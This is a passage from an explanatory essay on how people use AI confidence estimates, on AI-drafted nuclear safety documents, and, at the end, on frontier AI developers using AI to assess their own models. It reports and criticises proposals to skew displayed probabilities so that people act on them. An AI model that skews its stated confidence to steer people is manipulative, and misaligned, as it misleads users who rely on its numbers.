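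AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did best where people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI.

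The potential gain was large in both tasks. If people and AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People came close to that limit on birds but fell far short of it on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This judgment mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

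The result does not show that a hospital should remove the nurse. Nobody can be sure in advance whether the person or the machine will do better on a new set of cases. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the higher average from a small experiment tends to overstate how good the better performer is. Finally, g measures average performance on tasks that researchers chose to study, so it gives little information about rare, severe failures.

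The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers reduces this shortfall to −0.20.

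The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the abstract decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions. These checks are too small to rule out systematic mistakes. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it does not update the evidence on conventional medical risk scores. But two sets of studies with little overlap found effects in the same direction, so the loss was probably not limited to older systems.

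Both analyses favour dividing the work between people and AI. In most decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then had to reconcile the two decisions. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task, too few for a clear result. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Deferral rules like those proposed for breast screening divide the work by case.

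The 2024 analysis also found that showing the machine's confidence made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers pay less attention to it. But that result is an average over informative and uninformative confidence numbers. Later experiments varied the quality of those numbers.

### Calibrated probabilities that barely changed decisions

Many classifiers are overconfident. An engineer can correct this after training by adjusting the model's stated probabilities to match how often the predicted outcomes occurred in a separate set of cases. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this correction changes what people do.

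The researchers recruited American workers on a crowdsourcing site. In one task, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan. They then saw the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay and could revise their rating. Each person saw twenty cases and learned the outcome of each. The researchers measured how strongly people's ratings correlated with the model's predictions.

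Calibration cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But the correlation with people's ratings rose only marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans.

The researchers then added a correction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight that a person gives to a stated probability p is

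w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from an earlier survey of Americans.

| Stated probability | Weight that people give it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 79% |

The correction approximately inverts the formula, so the system shows people 10% to make them act as though the chance were 17%. In both tasks, people's ratings followed the predictions significantly more closely with calibration and this correction than with calibration alone. Their answers to a direct question about how much they trusted the model did not change.

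This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. Correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall with the predictions, so it can miss errors that matter to someone who compares a probability with a threshold. Nizri and colleagues also measured agreement with the model, which does not show whether participants made good decisions. The participants were lay people, in groups of only 30 or 35, who could lose at most ten cents on a loan decision.

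The correction could be dangerous where people compare numbers with a threshold. A calibrated risk of 3.6% would appear on the screen as about 1%. The official in the dam example, who orders an evacuation when the risk is above 2%, would then tell people to stay, even though the calibrated risk is above that threshold. The correction suits people who react to a number intuitively, but a developer can't assume that every user does.

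A related proposal is to exaggerate the machine's confidence. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This can work if people otherwise ignore good advice. In the Ohio State study, people followed bad advice too readily, and exaggeration would presumably have made that worse.

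### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A machine's stated confidence can also help people see which of its answers to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public twenty logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions instead of using a real AI, making ten right and ten wrong.

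The researchers called the confidence well calibrated when it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. On those puzzles, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the suggestion, compared with 2 points on puzzles where the confidence was high for a wrong suggestion or low for a right one.

When a wrong suggestion came with high confidence, more people abandoned a right answer for it, though most still kept their own. Low confidence in a right suggestion had a stronger effect. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the odds of rejecting a right suggestion rather than accepting it were 0.54 when the stated confidence was high and 6.29 when it was low, so low stated confidence led most of them to reject the right suggestion.

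Fregosi and colleagues use "calibration" to mean something closer to discrimination, which here is how well the confidence label separates right answers from wrong ones. This may explain why they found a much larger effect than Nizri and colleagues, whose calibration method changed the confidence numbers but hardly changed their order.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested discrimination directly. They showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 rounds. The third column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the assistant had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.50 the confidence is no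 better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

| Assistant | AI accuracy | Discrimination | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| C | 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| E | 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Assistant E was right less often than assistant A, but people who worked with it scored 11 points higher. They could accept its confident answers and rely on their own eyes for the rest, while people with assistant A could do little better than copy it.

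If an assistant is right with probability a, its confidence is a perfect guide, and a person working alone is right with probability h on the cases it gets wrong, the best possible accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h.

If h is people's accuracy before advice, the limit is 84% with assistant D and 81% with assistant E. Participants came within about six points of the limit with D and three points with E.

The exception is when the person is only guessing. They should then always follow the machine, so only its accuracy matters. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

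Participants in the dot experiment also saw the correct answer after every round, so they could learn how reliable the assistant's stated confidence was. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that a patient whose mammogram looked clear had cancer, and a satellite operator may never see a collision. Experiments with instant feedback probably overstate how well people in those jobs would use a machine's stated confidence.

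### When a higher number should count for less

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead a sensible user who has information the machine lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), proved this for decisions with two options. The problem comes from how the machine's confidence combines with the user's own.

Suppose a doctor sees 400 patients. Before she looks at the machine's estimates, her suspicion of disease is low for half of them and high for the other half. The machine estimates each patient's chance of disease at either 40% or 55%.

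| | Machine states 40% | Machine states 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion is low | 30 of 100 ill | 20 of 100 ill |
| Doctor's suspicion is high | 50 of 100 ill | 90 of 100 ill |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 110 of the 200 it gives 55%. The doctor's judgment is also useful, because 25% of the patients she isn't worried about are ill, compared with 70% of the others. But among the patients she isn't worried about, those given 55% are less likely to be ill than those given 40%.

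This could happen if the machine raises its estimate when a patient's heart is beating fast. A doctor who sees the fast heartbeat and still isn't worried may know that the patient has just climbed the stairs.

If a test costs 1 and a missed illness costs 4, the decision threshold is 25%. The doctor should test everyone except the low-suspicion patients whom the machine rates at 55%. This results in 300 tests and 20 missed illnesses, for a total cost of 300 + 20 × 4 = 380. No sensible doctor would guess this rule, because it requires her to test a patient rated at 40% but not a similar patient rated at 55%. If she follows the natural rule that a higher number never makes a test less necessary, her lowest possible total cost is 400.

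Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the machine's confidence aligned with the person's when such reversals don't occur. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the doctor would first enter their suspicion, and the machine would then show 30%, 20%, 50% or 90%. The researchers prove that with perfect alignment, at least one of the best possible rules always treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act, but they don't prove that people will find such a rule.

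Separate calibration requires people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This takes time but prevents the machine from influencing the first judgment, as with the alerts in the German screening study. Calibration also requires past cases in which the same kind of user stated their confidence, so a new group of doctors might need a new calibration.

The 2023 paper compared four tasks in which people had received AI advice, and its results suggested that alignment may lead to better decisions. A later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), deliberately varied the alignment. People saw part of a pile of red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, with help from an AI. As the paper's title indicates, alignment affected how useful the AI was. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*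 (2026), which reuses the data, reports 703 participants and describes one group whose AI the researchers had adjusted to improve alignment. A card game works well for isolating the effect because the researchers know the exact odds and control what the person and the AI can each see, whereas in a hospital nobody has a complete list of what the doctor knows and the machine doesn't.

### A set of answers with a guaranteed success rate

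Instead of one answer with a probability, a machine can return a set of answers that will contain the true one at a chosen rate. The method is called conformal prediction, and developers can add it to a model they have already trained. In a common version, they hold back n cases with known answers. If q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, the case gets a score of 1 − q, so a high score means that the model did badly. They choose a tolerated error rate α and find the score t in position

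k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

when they list the scores from lowest to highest. For a new case, the system returns every answer whose own value of 1 − q is at most t.

With 99 past patients and α = 10%, k is 90. If the ninetieth score is 0.8, the system lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a patient to whom the model gives a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot in the lung and 5% of something else, the system lists pneumonia and heart failure.

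The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it depends only on how the scores rank. If the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, and in 90 of them the set contains the true diagnosis. A poor model has to return larger sets to meet the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes this as hedging, since the system gains certainty by offering more options.

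Conformal prediction's guarantee fails if new patients differ from the old ones, for example because the hospital has opened a children's ward or bought a new scanner. The method therefore gives no protection against the kind of extrapolation that misled NASA's engineers about Columbia.

The rate of 90% is also an average over all patients. A system could be right for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and only 45% of 100 with rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. A doctor who reads the guarantee as a 90% chance for the patient in front of her may be badly wrong.

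A more basic problem is that the sets don't account for how harmful each mistake would be. The set in the example leaves out the blood clot, which has a probability of 10%, though a doctor might reasonably want to investigate anything that dangerous at 2%. To apply p > C/L to each diagnosis, she needs its probability, which the set doesn't give.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not settle how a person should best use a prediction set. The mathematical guarantee applies to the set and does not ensure that the person will choose the right answer from it. A set may show more clearly than a single answer that several diagnoses fit the evidence. But the paper, which draws on earlier experiments with people, concludes that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

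### Confidence in words

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, often expresses confidence in a phrase such as "this is probably pneumonia". The model generates this phrase as text, and it may not match the probabilities the model computes internally. Developers can estimate confidence from those probabilities, or by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Li and Steyvers describe both methods as promising but treat the problem as unsolved.

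In 2025 research by Steyvers and others, people could better identify a language model's correct answers when its explanations communicated its confidence effectively. People in the dot experiment also benefited from confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones. Fluent expressions of doubt therefore don't help if the model uses them equally often in right and wrong answers.

People also disagree about what verbal expressions of confidence mean. Fregosi and colleagues used verbal labels in their puzzles because people generally find them easier to interpret than percentages, but they note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. Suppose a nurse should call a doctor when the chance of an emergency is above 10%, and a language model tells her that an emergency is "unlikely". She will call if she takes this to mean 20%, but not if she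 takes it to mean 5%. Managers could similarly interpret the Columbia engineers' statement that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue in more than one way.

A buyer cannot infer from a model's accuracy that its confidence is reliable. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on multiple-choice tests and found that how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied widely. On one test, this ability correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy (0.84). The study measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities, not from the wording of their answers, and the models, which included Llama 2, are now several generations old. A hospital that wanted to rely on a newer model's "probably" would have to count how often the model was right when it used the word, preferably on the hospital's own patients.

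## Nuclear licensing: safety documents drafted by AI

Before a company can build a nuclear reactor in the United States, it has to submit documents showing that the reactor will be safe. Language models have begun to draft parts of these documents. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI system had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, and said a team usually needs four to six weeks to do this. People still have to decide whether the document is correct, and drafting it faster doesn't shorten that work.

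### Who analyses and who decides

The company applying for a nuclear license does its own safety analysis. Its engineers describe the plant, work out what could go wrong and explain how the design prevents or contains it. A company officer signs the application under oath, and the company is responsible for the plant's safety for as long as it runs.

The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, review the application, ask questions and do some of their own calculations. The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a second opinion on major cases. The Commission itself, which has up to five members, then makes the decision or delegates it to senior staff, as it does for most changes to existing licences. Staff who disagree can file a differing professional opinion, which works much like NASA's formal dissent.

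The Department of Energy has a separate process for demonstration reactors that it authorises itself. The developer first writes a preliminary documented safety analysis, which covers the design, its hazards and possible accidents, and then writes a fuller version before the plant operates. A developer who later wants to sell the same design commercially must rework this material into the form the Commission requires. The Department used the AI system to do this reworking.

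### A reactor accident as an event tree

The applicant conveys much of its confidence to the regulator through probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways an accident could unfold and estimates how often each would happen. The Commission published the first major study of this kind in 1975. *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 AI Now Institute report by the safety specialists Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, says that the study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the Commission moved away from it in 1979. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using the method more widely.

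An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor core until its control batteries run down, and operators have until then to restore power.

| Sequence | Calculation | Times per million years | Core damage? |
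|---|---|---|---|
| A diesel starts | 0.02 × 0.995 | 19,900 | No |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5 | No |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Diesels fail, pump fails | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.05 | 5 | Yes |

The last two rows add up to a core-damage frequency of 14.5 in a million per year from this cause. A full assessment repeats this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, floods and other starting events, and adds the results.

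A bad assumption may not be visible in the total. If each diesel fails 4% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.04² = 0.16% of the time. But contaminated fuel could stop both. If a tenth of all failures have a shared cause like this, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.04 + (0.9 × 0.04)², or about 0.5%, the figure in the table. This is about three times the risk that an analyst would report by assuming independence.

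Accident records can't show which total is right, because core damage is too rare. If other causes add 40 in a million per year, the plant's total is 54.5 in a million per year, and a fleet of 100 such plants would average one damaged core in about 180 years. Engineers can count how often diesel generators fail to start, but they can't check the calibration of the total risk estimate that way.

### Why the number does not decide alone

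The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the agency's staff use such figures when the owner of a licensed plant requests a change. The first test is how much the change would raise the core-damage frequency.

| Increase per million reactor-years | How the staff treat the request |
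|---|---|
| Less than 1 | They consider it, but if the plant's total may be well above 100, the owner should look for ways to lower it |
| 1 to 10 | They consider it only if the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | They would not normally consider it |

In our example, the owner might want to take a diesel out of service for longer maintenance, which raises the chance of losing both diesels from 0.5% to 0.6%. The frequency in the event tree rises by a fifth, or 2.9 in a million. This brings the plant's total to 57.4 in a million, so the request passes the first test. It must also pass a second test on the frequency of large releases of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action, where the limits are ten times stricter.

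The owner must still satisfy four other principles. The change must comply with current regulations unless the owner is asking for an exemption, leave sufficient safety margins, and be consistent with defence in depth, and the owner must monitor its effects afterwards.

Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that the public doesn't depend on any one of them. The plant should withstand hazards, prevent core damage if something fails, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and be in a place where people can shelter or leave. The Commission values these layers partly because they can protect against failures that nobody thought to include in the calculation. It also prefers built-in equipment to procedures that people must carry out. If the owner planned to cover for the missing diesel with a portable generator and extra staff training, the reviewers could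 object even though the calculated increase in risk is small.

An owner who combines several changes should not offset more risk from fairly likely events with less risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes, even if total risk falls. This is sensible because the estimates for rare events are usually the least reliable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deliberately blurred the boundaries between the rows, and its staff examine a request more closely the nearer it comes to a boundary. The staff can use discretion there, but owners permitted to approve some of their own changes can't. If the result exceeds a limit, such an owner must treat the test as failed or apply to the Commission. The burden of justifying the methods and data is on the owner, the reverse of what happened to the engineers who analysed Columbia's foam strike.

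The guide covers light-water reactors, the kind in commercial use in the United States, and would not directly apply to the gas-cooled design in the Energy Department's demonstration. But it shows that a core-damage frequency in a safety document is of little use to reviewers without the assumptions about diesel generators, fuel and operators used to calculate it.

### How earthquake studies record disagreement

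Experts often disagree about which earthquake model to use, and few sites have records of strong shaking that could resolve the disagreement. In the 1980s two large studies estimated very different earthquake hazards for the same sites in the eastern United States. The Commission, the Energy Department and the electricity industry's research institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which responded in 1997 with a procedure for using expert judgement.

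In the more demanding forms of this process, some experts argue for their own models at a series of workshops. A separate team questions them and must evaluate every defensible model, including those its members dislike. The team weights each model and records its reasons, while peer reviewers follow the work from the start. Nobody has to agree on a single model, because the purpose is to represent the range of views that the evidence allows.

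Imagine three models that put the frequency of shaking beyond the plant's design at 10, 40 and 200 in a million per year. The team gives them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. The weighted average is

0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 63 in a million.

The least favoured model contributes 40 of the 63 in a million. A committee that voted for the best model would have reported 40 in a million and left out the source of most of the estimated risk. The weights reflect incomplete knowledge, so new measurements could change them, and a reviewer who sees all three branches knows which measurement would matter most. An engineer or language model that reduces the study to "63 in a million" removes that information.

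### The Gordian demonstration

The system in the March announcement was Gordian, made by Everstar. Its main input was the preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a hypothetical design from the National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that Gordian also had the safety analyses for the laboratory's site and for a test facility there, along with federal regulations and the Commission's public document database. The result was only chapter 5 of an application.

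Gordian finds relevant passages in these documents, and a language model uses them to write the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Experts wrote instructions for each step that set out what every section must contain and which regulations apply. The instructions also required the model to cite its sources and follow routines for checking its work.

The Department says the tool "comprehensively identified" information that was missing or incomplete for an application, but its announcement doesn't list any of it. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool could find missing, derived or inconsistent information across the source documents, and that gaps in the draft reflected gaps in the preliminary analysis. Finding these gaps could be the most useful part of the work, since engineers could use a list of them to decide what to do next. The Department did not report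 comparing the tool's list with one made independently by experts, which would be necessary to judge whether it was comprehensive.

One expert then reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The expert judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. In its announcement, the Department did not give an error rate, the number of corrections the expert made or the length of the review. Without the review time, the comparison of one day with four to six weeks may be between an unchecked draft and a finished one.

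The spokesperson named one weakness, that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs between 650 and 750 °C and must never exceed 900 °C. A document that gives 900 °C as the top of the operating range would remove the margin between normal operation and danger. Both numbers would be real and correctly cited, so a reviewer who only checked the numbers against their sources would miss the mistake.

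The Department plans to add a scoring rubric that will give Gordian's performance a "confidence grade". It has not said what scale it will use or how the grade will relate to errors. As described, the grade would apply to the tool as a whole, but an engineer needs to know which of several thousand statements to doubt. A tool with a high grade could still be wrong about the coolant limit, and the grade wouldn't be a probability that the reactor is safe. A separate AI agent is also planned, to check drafts against the Commission's guidance before an applicant submits them.

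The demonstration mainly tested redrafting. People had already designed the reactor and analysed its hazards, and Gordian reorganised their work for a different regulator. The Department says the tool also has physics and engineering functions, so that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred". But a new safety analysis would require choosing which accidents to consider, which failure rates to use and whether to assume that the diesels fail independently. Converting an existing document well is little evidence that a system can make those choices.

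### A test that published its errors

Idaho National Laboratory has been more open about a different tool. For *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft system draft the introductory chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described the same kind of generic gas reactor, installed in a test facility that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

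The system split the source documents into chunks, retrieved the ones that best matched each section's prompt, and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers accepted chunks with relevance scores as low as 20%, the draft included plausible features of nuclear sites in general, such as a secondary control centre, that had no clear basis in the sources. At 100%, it omitted specifics such as the wind and snow loads. The system also couldn't read tables or images, where engineers had put many of the important values.

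Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found that it gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the facility's maximum. It included boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the system's AI agents.

In a separate comparison on one section, the system gave the limit on leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the figure in the design document was 5,500. How serious this error is depends on where the figure is used. In a calculation of the radiation dose from an accident, it would nearly double the assumed leak and make the plant look less safe than it is. In the plant's test procedures, it would let operators pass a building that leaks almost twice as much as the accident analysis allows.

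GPT-4o was already old by then, but the government cloud that the laboratory used did not yet offer a newer model. The researchers gave the same section to two newer chatbots and scored all three results from 1 to 5.

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

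The newer models were clearly better, but the scores also show that such text is hard to grade. GPT-5.2 got full marks for factual correctness although it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Omissions can be as dangerous as false statements, but they don't make a text factually incorrect.

Sinha Roy and colleagues praised Claude's account of the same system for its detail. The passage they quote describes "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four sensor channels can trigger a shutdown, but then refers to three independent channels. They don't comment on the discrepancy. Perhaps the fourth channel is somewhere else, or the design documents conflict. The difference matters to a risk assessment because, if each channel fails independently 1% of the time, two-out-of-four voting fails about 4 times in a million and two-out-of-three about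 300 times. Shared causes of failure would narrow the gap, but a reviewer should still ask which number of channels is right.

The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would take about half as long as writing the document by hand. Nobody timed the work, and the researchers acknowledge that no objective standard exists for scoring AI-written nuclear documents. The time saved may be greater with newer models, or smaller if analysts need longer than they expect to find errors like the one in the leak rate.

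The Energy Department's March announcement makes the larger claim that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review by up to 50%, and attributes it to a recent study by the Innovation Center. The wording closely matches a methods paper from the same laboratory, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. In that paper, the 50% is a potential reduction from a proposed approach, not a measured result. The later test gives some support for the claim about drafting time but none for the claim about review.

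### What companies and the regulator use AI for

TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Its founder, Bill Gates, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to handle paperwork such as the Commission's permits, according to Cowboy State Daily. Jackson Harter, who builds reactor models at Idaho National Laboratory, told the paper that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents in much less time than usual. Westinghouse offers its own language model for licensing work, trained on the company's nuclear data.

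A project at the University of Wyoming comes closer to producing new analysis. Laura de Sousa Oliveira and her colleagues are developing a system in which a language model links programs that predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. The model transfers data between the programs and catches common errors, while the programs, which engineers already trust, do the physics calculations. Her group tests its AI tools on problems with known answers, which is a better check than reading the output for plausibility, at least within the tested range.

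The Commission itself plans to connect generative AI to the search system for its document database, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Nicholas Buggs, the Commission's chief enterprise architect, said in March that subject experts always validate what the agency's AI produces (FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*). FedScoop also names the Commission as a partner in the Gordian demonstration, but the Energy Department's announcement does not. The discrepancy matters because the Commission would have to review applications written with the tool.

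The standard of proof is higher for AI that monitors a running plant. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw considerable value in real-time monitoring but concluded that it remains difficult to justify technically. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI's output isn't enough where safety consequences are high (American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*).

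### Is writing the document part of the safety work?

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that using AI to draft licensing documents misses their purpose, which is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. An engineer who has to explain in writing why two diesel generators won't fail together may realise that they share a fuel tank. If a language model writes a fluent explanation instead, nobody may notice the shared tank.

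They also expect errors that reviewers will struggle to find, because of automation bias and because the text will look competent. Careful checking could then take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite NASA researchers who found no study of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work, and who warned that such automation might "set the human up to fail". The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting. Neither author opposes nuclear power. Guerra argues in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe "because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from failures.

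Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a test in which leading models answered fewer than half the factual questions correctly, but those models had to answer from memory, whereas Gordian works from source documents. To show that checking AI output takes more time than the AI saves, they rely on a METR study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The study covered software work with early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about licensing work in late 2026.

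The Energy Department replies that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". This is a fair answer to the point about understanding in the Gordian demonstration, where experts had already thought through and written the preliminary analysis. It is less convincing when an AI system writes the first version, because the engineers then learn about the plant mainly by correcting the text, and they are unlikely to learn much from a section that seems fine.

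People who use the tools partly agree. Harter says AI gets "maybe" 70 to 90% of the way, and that the expert must examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it. De Sousa Oliveira doesn't want her students to use AI while they learn the calculations, because they need to know what the process looks like. If a company lets AI draft everything, it may eventually have few engineers who have built a safety argument from scratch, and it would need those engineers to check the drafts.

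Validation also has to catch nearly every error. Suppose a 208-page draft makes ten checkable statements per page and 1% of them are wrong, so it contains about 21 errors. An expert who catches 90% of them misses about two. If the errors are like the leak rate, either could matter, and the count excludes anything the draft omitted. An applicant could reduce the danger by having one engineer write the main safety argument without AI and another trace every number in the draft to its source, but this would use up much of the time AI saved.

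### Does the regulator have time to check?

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff are meant to catch what the applicant misses, but they don't recheck everything. *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* describes how owners of light-water reactors can show that their basic risk assessment is sound. The staff can then skip an in-depth review of it and concentrate on key assumptions and areas where peer reviewers raised concerns. This works well if mistakes are most common where the engineering is hardest. But a language model can also get a routine figure wrong in a descriptive section, where an experienced reviewer would not expect trouble.

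The Commission's review of an application from NuScale, which designs small reactors, took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to the methods paper by Sinha Roy and colleagues. At that average rate of about eight pages an hour, one person would need 26 hours, or more than three working days, to review a 208-page chapter, while AI can produce another chapter every day.

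An executive order of May 2025 required the Commission to set fixed deadlines, with at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. If a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, a review of NuScale's size would need about 93 full-time reviewers to meet that deadline, or 46 over three years. The Commission has also been losing staff. If a tenth of the 93 left and nobody replaced them, the review would take 20 months. If the application were also 50% longer, the review would take 30 months.

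AI drafting could easily make applications longer, because extra text takes the applicant almost no effort to produce. The analysts who reviewed the Microsoft system's chapter complained of too much detail in overviews, "fluffy" language and the same information in several sections. Repetition also gives reviewers more to check, since a leak rate that appears in six places must be the same in all six.

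Some applications will need less work than NuScale's. In July 2026 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) wrote to the Commission's chairman about proposed rules that would match requirements to the risk of each type of reactor, so a microreactor should need less review than a large plant. Software can also help reviewers, for instance by finding every place where a value appears and flagging conflicts. Such a tool only has to point to the relevant passages, which a person can check directly.

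But the same proposed rules are part of a wholesale revision of the Commission's regulations, so its staff are learning new requirements while working to shorter deadlines. In August 2026 the Commission also asked for public comments on draft guidance for its reviewers on how to evaluate risk assessments (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026)). Keeping the promise that "experts validate" therefore depends on staffing as much as on the technology. An applicant could make validation easier by submitting, with each AI-drafted chapter, a record of who checked which statements, how long the checks took and what they corrected.

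## Releasing frontier AI models: AI systems that help assess AI systems

The developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly judge for themselves whether their models are safe, whereas a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to convince an independent regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, assess the risks of their own models, and their executives decide whether to train a model further or release it. Both also use AI for part of the analysis, and that AI may be closely related to the model under assessment, or even the same model.

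### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead.

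The executives then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

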